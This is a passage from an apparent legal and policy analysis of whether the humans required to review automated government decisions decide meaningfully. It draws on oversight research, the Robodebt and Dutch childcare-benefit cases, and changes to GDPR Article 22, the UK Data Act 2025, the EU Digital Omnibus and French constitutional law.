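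The severity test can also require a human decision where human judgment adds nothing. Retirement pensions have large and lasting effects, but the amount may depend only on someone's contributions and date of birth. An official who made the final decision would either confirm the amount or introduce a mistake, and the pensioner would wait longer for the money.

### Where the tests disagree

German and Finnish law would allow software to issue a €200,000 tax assessment that follows from fixed rules, with no facts in dispute, but the Canadian test would probably require a human because of the amount. For a waiver of the €5 late fee, Section 35a requires a person because the statute contains the word "may", while the Canadian test would place the waiver at the lowest level, which doesn't require a human. If a trained model decided on the waiver, the objection under Finnish law would be that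 a model was used, and under Italian law that no official was involved.

A law could combine the tests by requiring a human wherever a decision involves discretion or has serious effects. This would catch more of the decisions that need a person, including both the hardship supplement and the large tax assessment. But it would also prevent automation wherever either test alone does, so the pensioner and the library's readers would both have to wait for an official.

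The tests also differ in who applies them. § 35a requires a legal provision before an authority can automate, but Finnish authorities judge for themselves which cases need individual assessment, German tax offices set their own risk criteria, and Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires. An administration that wants to save staff has an interest in finding that no human is needed, so a test that looks strict in the statute may be much looser in practice.

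The housing-benefit office could avoid or satisfy most of these rules by keeping its clerk. If she approves each letter, the decisions are not fully automated, so § 35a and the Finnish restrictions no longer apply. She would be the responsible official in Italy and the human who makes the final decision in Canada. She would still have 90 seconds per file, and her screen would still not show the holiday payment.

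## Do the humans whom the law requires actually decide?

Often they don't, or they decide no better than the machine would alone. In most studies, people who review a machine's output miss many of its mistakes and sometimes add their own, although in some workplaces they catch a good share of them. Nearly all of this evidence concerns older scoring tools, which turn data about a person into a number or category. There is much less evidence on language models.

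### A survey of 41 policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14, including Canada's directive, stress that people must keep their discretion. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely. Green found the documents by searching recent legislation, research and news, so these counts do not measure how common each approach is worldwide.

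Green first claims that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from scores that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant, but in several places they did so to detain people who would have been released if the judges had followed the tool. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

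A reviewer who often disagrees with the machine can therefore do harm too. Suppose the housing-benefit software decides 100 claims and gets 90 right. An official corrects six of the ten mistakes but also changes nine of the correct decisions, which leaves 87 right. Her review is more than nominal, since she changes 15 decisions, but three more people receive a wrong decision than if she had left the software's decisions alone.

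This example assumes that everyone agrees on the right answer. That is reasonable for a benefit formula but less so for a judge's decision, because judges have to weigh factors that a risk score leaves out. A judge's override may be a good decision even if it looks like a mistake when measured against the score. Green accepts that risk scores omit relevant factors, but doubts that people can reliably combine a score with those factors. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight than they otherwise would have.

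The second claim is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. If legislators believe an official will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether a tool is good enough to use at all. The people who chose the tool can then take credit when it works and blame the official when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green sees a milder version of this at the Austrian employment service AMS, which praised its algorithm as precise and objective but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

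Green supports this claim less directly than the first. The survey shows what the policies require, and the examples show who blamed whom, but neither shows that legislators would have rejected these tools if they could not have promised human oversight, though it is at least plausible that some would have. Green would keep human review but require an agency, before using a tool, to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain democratic approval.

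### Experiments on people who review machines

Not every experiment finds that people defer to machines. In two experiments, researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

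In the second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction made no significant difference. The researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, and did not find this effect of ethnic background. The scandal may have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

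Selective agreement can be unfair even if it reduces the number of mistakes. Suppose the housing-benefit software wrongly refuses ten tenants from the majority and ten from a minority. A clerk who finds some refusals more believable than others corrects six for the majority and two for the minority. She has cut the mistakes from 20 to 12, but eight of those left affect minority tenants and only four affect the majority.

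The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a much larger experiment on discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe three steps:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received a small loan that tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.
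2. The researchers trained models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other data, and the "fair" ones did not.
3. That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. One group had no AI, one had the fair model and one had the generic model. They earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

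The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Still, participants were equally likely to follow either kind. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the people who used them discriminated against women and Italians. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. On average, German participants preferred Germans and Italian participants preferred Italians, and they could still act on this preference when the model ignored nationality.

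These results are a problem for the AI Act's duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The experiment's warning was about discrimination rather than over-reliance, but it was clear and specific, and people who received it still followed the discriminatory model no less often than the fair one.

However, participants followed the AI's advice in only 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. If the AI always recommended one of the two applicants, someone choosing by coin toss would have agreed with it about half the time. The advice seems to have had only a small influence on people's decisions, but it still changed who was chosen.

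Participants could also earn more by following the biased models. In the researchers' tests, these generic models predicted performance correctly about 91–92% of the time, compared with about 85% for the fair ones. The experiment is therefore a better guide to offices that reward staff for results than to those that reward fairness. The participants were also private-sector professionals working online for a few euros, and no applicant could appeal.

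Follow-up interviews are consistent with this. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, report that participants generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 volunteers took part in the interviews and workshops, so their accounts offer a possible explanation of the results but do not test it.

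Expertise does not solve the problem either. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, published a review of research called *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions made the radiologists significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation.

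### Language models

The people in these experiments reviewed scoring tools, image classifiers or small statistical models. None of the experiments used a language model, so the results apply to today's AI only by analogy.

*Humanwashing*, a position paper by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies that combined people with AI. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses in decision tasks and gains in creating content. It also led to losses where the AI was better than the humans, and gains where it was not. If this pattern holds, a human reviewer will add less to the quality of decisions as the AI improves.

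In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates why with an imaginary diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%. To improve on the system, the doctors would have to recognise the 10% of cases it gets wrong, although they make more mistakes than it does. But the article notes that people who use such a system may do slightly better than people without one. An office that used to decide every claim by hand might therefore make better decisions after giving its caseworkers an AI system, even if the system alone would do better still.

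Language models might make review harder because they can write a complete refusal with fluent reasons, whereas a scoring tool only shows the clerk a number. In the antidepressant experiment, an easy explanation made wrong advice more harmful, and a well-written letter could have a similar effect. But the office could also have the model list doubtful points for the clerk to check, such as whether the tenant's €150 payment was regular income. An experiment with real caseworkers could show which effect is stronger.

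### Reviewers who catch mistakes

The clearest evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. When someone there reports suspected child neglect or abuse, software estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Staff then decide whether to investigate. Green cites an evaluation which found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

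Several features of that workplace may have helped. The staff consider the report as well as the score, and supervisors have full discretion. The score also measures something different from what they have to decide. Someone who has just heard that a child came to school with bruises has a reason to distrust a low score, whereas the housing-benefit clerk sees only the income of €2,050 and has no reason to doubt it.

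The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers, also gives examples of successful oversight: child-welfare experts who corrected wrong advice, drivers who took over from an autonomous car in time, and the many early ChatGPT users who easily spotted its factual errors. In all three cases, people could compare the output with something they could see or already knew. In the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

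Green also sees some room for improvement. In experiments, people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A rule requiring this would change the clerk's job considerably, because she would have to work out the tenant's benefit herself instead of looking at a finished refusal.

### Poland, the Netherlands and Australia

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help each person could get. Staff could change the category, but did so for fewer than one person in a hundred.

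Working conditions in the job centres suggest that the low rate of changes was not simply a sign of good software. The EDPS reports that staff had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to change a category. The screens also made it difficult to judge whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, and so partly took away the authority to decide that staff still had by law.

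In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax administration used a risk model to select applications for officials to check by hand. The problem was that the officials did not know why the model had selected each application. Gaudeul and colleagues list the case among the scandals in which automated systems led to discrimination.

An official in this position cannot check the model's reasoning, because she does not know what it is. If the model picked a family partly because of a parent's nationality, the file will not show it. She knows only that the file is supposed to be suspicious, which may encourage her to look for faults. She will often find one, such as a missing signature, in a thick file of childcare invoices, and it will seem to confirm that the model was right.

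Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the effect of incentives. From 2016 to 2019, a computer system compared the income benefit recipients reported with tax office data, and the authorities demanded money back if the figures did not match. The scheme spread annual income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work and were entitled to benefits.

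According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for reviewing Robodebt's debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review. Internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued rather than their accuracy. The employees had the power to stop a wrong notice and could have understood why it was wrong, but stopping it would have hurt their performance figures.

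These cases became known because they went badly. Journalists and courts have little reason to investigate an office where reviewers correct the software's mistakes, so the cases cannot show how often human review fails, but they do show that it can fail for different reasons. A Dutch official with more time still would not have known why the model had chosen a file, and explaining the income calculation would not have changed the Australian targets.

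The Polish and Dutch systems were scoring tools, and Robodebt relied on data matching and simple arithmetic, so none of the three was a language model.

### The EDPS's conditions

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a technical means to intervene, access to the relevant information, real power to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she actually tries to prevent harm. The EDPS adds that the organisation should give her enough time, adequate training and decent working conditions. The EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation in its paper, so these are recommendations, not requirements it finds in the GDPR or the AI Act.

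Intention is the main addition to the definition of meaningful human involvement. A clerk could have authority, information, time and competence and still approve every refusal because her manager praises her for speed.

Researchers have tested some of the conditions much better than others:

| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Means to override | American judges and risk scores | Judges often override, but frequently in harmful ways |
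| Information | Experiments with explanations | Mixed, and simple explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Real power to override | Polish job centres | Managers can discourage or forbid changes; this is a case, not an experiment |
| Fitting intentions | Interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment; Robodebt | People tend to follow their employer's priorities |
| Time | Research on aviation | Time pressure can make automation bias worse |
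| Training | Training that exposes people to system failures | It can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it |

The evidence on information is more complicated than the table shows. The EDPS also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was difficult and the explanation was simple. The effect may depend on whether an explanation helps a person check the result. For example, the clerk can find the mistake from "Income: €2,050, including a holiday payment of €150", but not from "Refused because income is too high", which only repeats the result.

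Time is the condition a government could measure most easily, but the EDPS cites no experiment that varied the minutes per file in a benefits office. Ninety seconds seems obviously too short for a refusal based on several documents. This research doesn't show whether five minutes would be enough, or whether a clerk would use an extra ten minutes to look for mistakes or to find reasons to agree.

### What the law measures

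The AI Act, the European guidelines on the GDPR and the French conditions of 2018 set neither a minimum time per case nor a share of mistakes that reviewers must find. An authority can document its staff's powers and training, and a court will find those documents easier to examine than how staff review cases in practice.

Lazcoz and de Hert argue that an individual right to human intervention reveals little about whether that intervention is meaningful. They propose that organisations use the data-protection impact assessments required by the GDPR to evaluate their reviewers continuously and show that the reviewers make a difference. The office would then bear the burden of proof instead of the tenant. But they admit that the GDPR gives organisations wide discretion in how they carry out these assessments, so the office could still choose an easy test.

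The most obvious measure is how often reviewers disagree with the machine, which the AMS promised to monitor. An external audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That is a reason to look more closely, but it does not settle whether the officers exercised judgment. Two clerks could each change five refusals in a hundred, with one correcting five mistakes and the other missing those mistakes and changing five correct decisions.

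To tell the two apart, the office must know the right answer in at least some cases. It could have experienced caseworkers decide a sample of cases again without seeing the software's result, or plant wrong refusals among the real ones and count how many the clerk finds. Airport security does something similar by inserting fake threats into X-ray images. The EDPS wants standard measures of how well oversight works, but no law requires a benefits office to collect them.

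An office also has a financial reason not to test how well its clerks review decisions. If a test showed that the clerk who approves 300 refusals a day needed 12 minutes per file, instead of 90 seconds, to find most mistakes, the office would need seven more clerks, because each could review only about 37 files a day.

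## Have these limits held since 1978?

The limits have held only partly since 1978. French and British authorities may now let software take some decisions that older law left to people, and in both countries an ordinary statute was enough to make the change. But over the same period the limits came to cover more kinds of decision, and people gained more rights after a decision. The EU is negotiating a further change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws.

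| Change | What a public body could decide by machine alone afterwards | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978 | Anything that did not judge behaviour from a profile of the person | First limit |
| EU directive of 1995 | Profile-based decisions, if a law authorised them and protected the person | Minimum for all member states |
| GDPR, from May 2018 | Decisions with serious effects, normally only if a law authorised them and protected the person | Wider limit |
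| French law of June 2018 | Most individual decisions, if they used no sensitive data and the authority could explain them | Exchange of safeguards |
| UK Act of 2025, from February 2026 | Most decisions that use no sensitive data, with safeguards afterwards | Reduction, partly offset |
| Digital Omnibus, not yet law | The same as under the GDPR, and possibly more where the body acts through contracts | Clarification for public powers, reduction for contracts |

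### The French ban of 1978

Article 2 of France's law of 6 January 1978 restricted decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. Authorities and private firms could not base such decisions solely on automated processing that produced a profile of the person or their personality. Courts could not base such decisions on a profile of this kind, even in part. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them.

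The ban on administrative decisions was narrow. The housing-benefit formula does not assess behaviour or produce a profile, so the office could have automated it in 1978 and sent our tenant her refusal without involving anyone. But if software had refused her the hardship supplement because tenants with her payment history tend to fall into arrears again, an official would have had to base the decision on something else as well. The law did not specify how much the official had to add, so nominal review has been a problem since the rule began.

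### The directive and the GDPR

In 1995, Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive required every member state to grant a similar right. It covered decisions with legal or significant effects that rested solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or conduct. It probably did not cover the housing-benefit formula. A national law could authorise automated decisions if it also protected the person's legitimate interests, but this protection did not have to involve a human.

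Member states implemented the directive differently. The British Data Protection Act 1998 let people object in writing to automated decisions, so an organisation could keep automating them until someone objected. France kept its ban and rewrote it in 2004, almost six years after the deadline. The new ban covered administrative decisions even if they involved no assessment of behaviour, but it exempted decisions that gave people what they had asked for. Software could therefore award the hardship supplement on the basis of a profile, but could not refuse it on that basis.

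The French ban had some force even in its last year. In August 2017 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, ordered the higher-education ministry to stop allocating places on non-selective university courses by algorithm alone. The software ranked applicants by home district, order of preference and family situation. The CNIL found that nobody intervened in the decisions, which broke the 2004 version of the ban.

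Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, widened the limit to cover automated processing "including profiling". The directive had covered only processing intended to evaluate someone. If the new wording is read broadly, even the housing-benefit formula now needs an authorising law. The GDPR also added rules on sensitive data and a right to human intervention in decisions based on a contract or consent. But it allowed an exception for explicit consent, which the directive had not.

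The main exception for public authorities stayed almost the same from 1995 to 2018. Parliament could authorise automated decisions if it also protected the people concerned. France made no general use of that option until the GDPR forced it to revise its law.

### What France exchanged in 2018

The French law of 20 June 2018 let authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, including refusals and profile-based decisions. But it set conditions, which the Conseil constitutionnel upheld, including that a person reconsider the case on appeal.

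Whether this was a loss depends on the decision. The housing-benefit formula had probably never needed a human under the old ban, so a tenant disputing €40 lost nothing and gained a right to an appeal that software alone could not decide. But when software refuses a tenant the hardship supplement because of her payment history, she now has to ask for an official to be involved, whereas before 2018 an official had to take part in the refusal.

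For her, the law replaced human review before the decision with human review after it. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 1,000 tenants. If officials review every refusal first and catch 30% of the mistakes, 300 tenants get their money. If the office automates the refusals, 10% of the tenants appeal, and officials correct 80% of those cases, only 80 tenants do. But if the earlier review was nominal and caught 5% of the mistakes, it helped just 50 tenants, and the change leaves people slightly better off. These percentages are invented, but an office could measure the real ones. Without them, it is hard to say whether the 2018 law improved or weakened protection.

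The rule for judges has barely changed since 1978. Article 47 of the French data-protection law still forbids a court to base a ruling that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality. This rule and the one for administrative decisions began in the same article, but parliament loosened only the administrative rule in 2018. One likely reason is that governments save far more by automating millions of administrative decisions than by automating court rulings.

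### The British Act of 2025

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In 2021, a government taskforce proposed to delete it, arguing that it made routine uses of AI too burdensome. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not go that far. It became law on 19 June 2025 and replaced Article 22 with four articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026:

- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.
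- **Article 22B** keeps a prohibition for significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data. The main exceptions are explicit consent, and a contract or a law combined with a substantial public interest.
- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for every other significant automated decision as well. People must receive information about it and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.
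- **Article 22D** lets the responsible minister issue regulations on several of these points, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Before February 2026, a British authority could normally make an automated decision only if a law required or authorised it. Such a law was often easy to find. Since 1998, a statute has let a computer take social-security decisions on the minister's behalf, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, advised that the law did not have to mention automation, and that a power to do something could be enough if automation was the most appropriate way of doing it.

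An authority now needs only a power to take the decision and a lawful ground for using the data. Suppose a city wants software to refuse applications for residents' parking permits. It used to have to argue that its general powers over parking authorised automated refusals, but now it only has to provide the safeguards. Applications for disabled people's parking permits contain health data, so for those the city still needs a law that requires or authorises the automated decision, as well as a substantial public interest.

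The safeguards changed less than the prohibition. Under the earlier British rules, an authority relying on a law had to notify the person in writing that software had taken the decision. The person then had one month to ask for a reconsideration or for a new decision that was not solely automated. Article 22C still guarantees information and human intervention, but it no longer requires the information to be in writing. It also drops the one-month deadline, so a tenant who only understands the letter after six weeks may be better off.

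Defenders of the Act can point out that the old authorisation requirement gave people little protection if almost any statutory power satisfied it. The clearer definition also makes it harder to pass off the clerk's 300 approvals a day as human decisions. In December 2025, the European Commission renewed its finding that Britain protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's.

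Critics object that the Act puts the burden on the person affected, who has to notice the decision and ask for a human. For public bodies, this was already largely true before 2026, because an authorised decision needed no human unless someone asked for one. The change is greater for private firms, which previously needed a contract, consent or a law to automate such decisions.

I find the minister's power in Article 22D more worrying for public administration. The minister could make a regulation that treats human involvement as meaningful whenever an official sees the file and has an override button, even if she has only 90 seconds per case. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such a regulation, but they normally cannot amend it. The government could then lower the protection without changing the wording of Articles 22A to 22C.

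Other recent changes have been mixed. The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 made Article 22 harder to avoid, and Italy's 2025 law reserves administrative decisions for people when authorities use AI. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### The Commission's new wording for Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions: contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent. The new text would instead permit such decisions, but only in those three cases. An automated decision could also count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make it.

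*Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. For public authorities, this objection is mostly about wording, because "forbidden unless the law authorises it" and "allowed only if the law authorises it" permit the same decisions. Under either version, a benefits office could automate a decision if a suitable statute authorised it, and not otherwise.

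The presentation could still matter in court. Judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might be less strict about the conditions of a permission. The CJEU was also interpreting the current wording when it said in SCHUFA that Article 22 contains a prohibition in principle. Lawyers for an authority could argue that the legislature had deliberately replaced that wording, although the word "only" would be a good counterargument.

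The Commission argued for the change mainly on grounds of legal certainty. That argument would have been stronger before SCHUFA settled that Article 22 is a ban. A new text would now clarify little on that question and might start a new dispute.

### Contracts are a different matter

The Commission's addition on contracts would change what organisations may do. Under the European guidelines on Article 22, an automated decision is not necessary for a contract if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective but less intrusive method. A bank whose staff could assess loan applications might therefore be unable to use the contract exception. Under the Commission's text, its staff's ability to do the work would no longer count against the bank.

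There is a good argument for this. A bank can nearly always hire more people to review applications, so on a very strict reading the contract exception would apply to almost nothing. Someone who wants a small loan on a Sunday evening may also prefer an answer within a minute to one on Tuesday. The customer would keep the right under Article 22(3) to have a person look at the case afterwards. But banks would send more refusals before anyone had read the application, so customers would have less protection, even if they got faster answers in return.

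The benefits office would gain nothing from the change, because it pays under a statute, not a contract. But public bodies also make contracts. A city-owned company might have 40 flats to let and 1,800 applicants, in a country where such a letting is an ordinary contract. At ten minutes per application, four officials working 37.5 hours a week would need two weeks to assess them all. Because this is slow but possible, full automation isn't necessary on a strict reading, and the company would need explicit consent or an authorising law for it. Under the Commission's wording, the company would have a much better case for letting software send all 1,760 refusals.

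The change's effect on public administration would therefore depend partly on how a country organises its services. A city that moves its housing, water supply or childcare into companies that deal with residents by contract could rely on an exception that its own offices normally cannot use.

### How the Council rewrote the proposal

The member states negotiate their common position in the Council. The first draft of that position, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from 20 February. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the draft because it appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. The draft also appeared to drop a narrower definition of personal data.

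Another draft followed in April. Recital 38 of the May draft, published as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restates the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* highlights this restatement.

However, Recital 38 keeps the Commission's point about contracts. The fact that a human could take a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one. This test compares automated methods only with each other, whereas the European guidelines also allow them to be compared with human decision-making.

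The recital ties this point to Article 22(2)(a), the contract exception, so it gives a public authority deciding under a statute no new argument. It would help the city's housing company, but less than changing the article itself would, because a recital can only guide a court on what "necessary" means.

In June, the presidency, which chairs the Council's negotiations, explained its approach in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It wanted to simplify without substantively changing the GDPR's core principles, and it noted that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine. Recital 38 was unchanged from May. The note lists many simplifications to the GDPR, but none concerns automated decisions.

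Some governments doubted that the compromise would simplify enough, and industry criticised it. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, from a coalition of business associations, argues that overlapping and contradictory digital rules create unnecessary costs and that the Council should not weaken the Commission's plans. That complaint may be fair for some reporting duties, but it is less convincing for Article 22 as it applies to public authorities, because they would still have needed the same authorising laws and safeguards under the Commission's text.

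The Council had planned to agree on its position at the end of June. It took the item off the agenda after eight member states led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). It agreed on a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026.

The mandate probably leaves the prohibition in place for public authorities. SCL, a British society for technology law, summarises the mandate's changes to the GDPR, from scientific research to data breaches, without mentioning Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* does not mention it either. A return to the Commission's version would have been a notable reversal, so these omissions are some evidence that it did not happen. They are much weaker evidence about the contract recital, since a summary could easily leave out one sentence. The recital had survived unchanged into the June text,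 and there is no sign that the member states later removed it.

The reported disputes were about other subjects. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, and that Germany objected to the cookie rules and the missing impact assessment. The mandate would also make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data by relying on their "legitimate interests", a legal ground that public authorities cannot use when performing their official tasks.

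### Changes outside Article 22

A tenant may lose more from a small change to her right to information under Article 15 of the GDPR than from a new version of Article 22. The Commission wanted to treat requests for this information as abuse if people made them for purposes other than protecting their data. An office could then have argued that the tenant's request was abusive because she was interested in her rent money rather than data protection.

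The Council's May draft dropped this test. An office could refuse a request as excessive if it showed that the person had an abusive intention, such as making the request only to claim compensation. But the draft's examples also include an intention to harm and burden public authorities. One tenant preparing her appeal should be safe under that wording. If a tenants' association helped 500 people send the same request in one week, the office might try to call the requests a campaign to burden it.

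By June, the Council was also considering an alternative under which "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive would be enough. The presidency warned that a lower burden of proof would affect people's rights and lead to more disputes. This change would make it easier for an office to withhold the explanation a person needs for an appeal, so it would weaken human reconsideration without changing the rule that guarantees it.

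The Council's May draft relaxes the duty to inform people when an organisation collects their data, but not for public authorities. A benefits office, for example, could not avoid informing applicants by claiming that they already know how it works.

The separate rule for police also stays the same for now. The May draft leaves the 2016 police directive to a later law, which should follow soon after the Omnibus. That law could revisit the rule on automated decisions in policing, where mistakes can be especially serious.

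### Parliament has yet to decide

The European Parliament has no position yet, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR part of the package, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, on the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the campaign group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party tend to favour looser digital rules. Centre-left members have mostly defended the current rules, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals.

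EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still calls for the EU to reject the whole package, despite the Council's deletions. For decisions that public authorities make under a statute, the Council's version of Article 22 would hardly justify rejection on its own. The contract recital and the limits on access requests are better reasons for concern, but Parliament could remove both and keep the rest of the package.

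Once Parliament has a position, it and the Council will negotiate the final text, with the Commission taking part. The Commission's version of Article 22 could return in those talks, because the Council's mandate is only a starting point. Until a new law takes effect, authorities in the EU must follow the current Article 22.

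## Does any higher law stop a legislature from removing these limits?

Higher law only partly prevents a legislature from removing these limits. A legislature that let opaque or error-prone software refuse people benefits, and left them no remedy, would probably breach the French constitution or the EU Charter. But neither text generally reserves administrative decisions for humans. Both protect access to a court and to an explanation better than they protect access to a human official.

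Under the bill to abolish human appeals in housing-benefit disputes worth less than €50 a month, a tenant whom the office owes €40 could still sue, but no official would ever have to open her file.

### Does the French constitution require the 2018 conditions?

An opponent of this bill in France could argue as follows:

1. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld automated decisions in 2018 because the statute contained certain safeguards, including an appeal that software alone may not decide.
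2. If the Conseil upholds a statute because of a safeguard, the constitution requires that safeguard.
3. Parliament therefore cannot abolish the appeal by ordinary statute.

The Conseil constitutionnel dismissed the senators' complaints because it found the safeguards for automated decisions appropriate. One complaint relied on Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which is part of the French constitution. Article 16 says that a society that does not guarantee rights has no constitution. If it required no safeguards for automated decisions, the Conseil could have dismissed the complaint without assessing them. A statute that authorised such decisions without any safeguards would therefore probably be unconstitutional.

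But the Conseil did not have to decide whether fewer safeguards would be enough, so the constitution may not require all of them. The Conseil also cited articles of an ordinary code as the source of the duty to disclose and the right of appeal, so it was largely describing law that parliament had already made.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), an explanatory note on the Parcoursup ruling, supports this reading. It says the Conseil inferred the ban on secret algorithms from the code. The code exempts protected secrets from its duty to disclose, so an authority that keeps its algorithm secret cannot meet the disclosure condition. If parliament rewrote the code, this inference would lose its basis.

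In the Parcoursup ruling, the Conseil held that the exemption for universities could not relieve them of publishing their criteria after the admissions round, because that would breach the right of access to administrative documents. French lawyers call this a reservation of interpretation, meaning that the provision is valid only if authorities apply it in that way. Such reservations are one way the Conseil states what it thinks the constitution requires, and its 2018 decision contains none about automated decisions.

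The bar on uncontrolled self-learning systems has a firmer basis than the appeal. If parliament let software set its own criteria, the senators could argue more forcefully that a machine had taken over the prime minister's power to make regulations under Article 21 of the constitution. But this argument protects people's authority to write the rules, so it would not entitle our tenant to a human decision.

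In *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français*, Guglielmi (2023) considers that digital technology has not truly become part of French constitutional law. The 2018 decision fits that view, since the Conseil had to rely on provisions from 1789 and 1958 that were not written for software.

### What parliament may repeal

The opponent of the bill has another argument, which doesn't depend on the 2018 conditions being constitutional. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision 86-210 DC, Loi portant réforme du régime juridique de la presse* (1986) holds that Parliament may amend or repeal earlier laws at any time, and may drop provisions it finds excessive or useless. But it may not use this power to strip constitutional requirements of their legal guarantees.

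In this case, Parliament wanted to replace the 1944 and 1984 rules on who could own newspapers. Readers would learn less about a newspaper's owners under the new law than under the old rules. The Conseil held that weaker rules are not unconstitutional merely because they are weaker, and that readers would still learn the essential facts.

The Conseil struck down the new limit on concentration. The limit prohibited buying a daily newspaper if the buyer would then control more than 30% of national circulation, but it counted only the buyer's own newspapers. If a publisher with 25% of circulation had its subsidiary buy newspapers with another 20%, only the subsidiary's 20% would count, although the group would hold 45%. The Conseil regarded a variety of daily newspapers as a constitutional objective in itself, and found that the new limit, combined with the repeal of the old rules, left this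 objective without legal protection. It also struck down the clause repealing the old rules, so they stayed in force.

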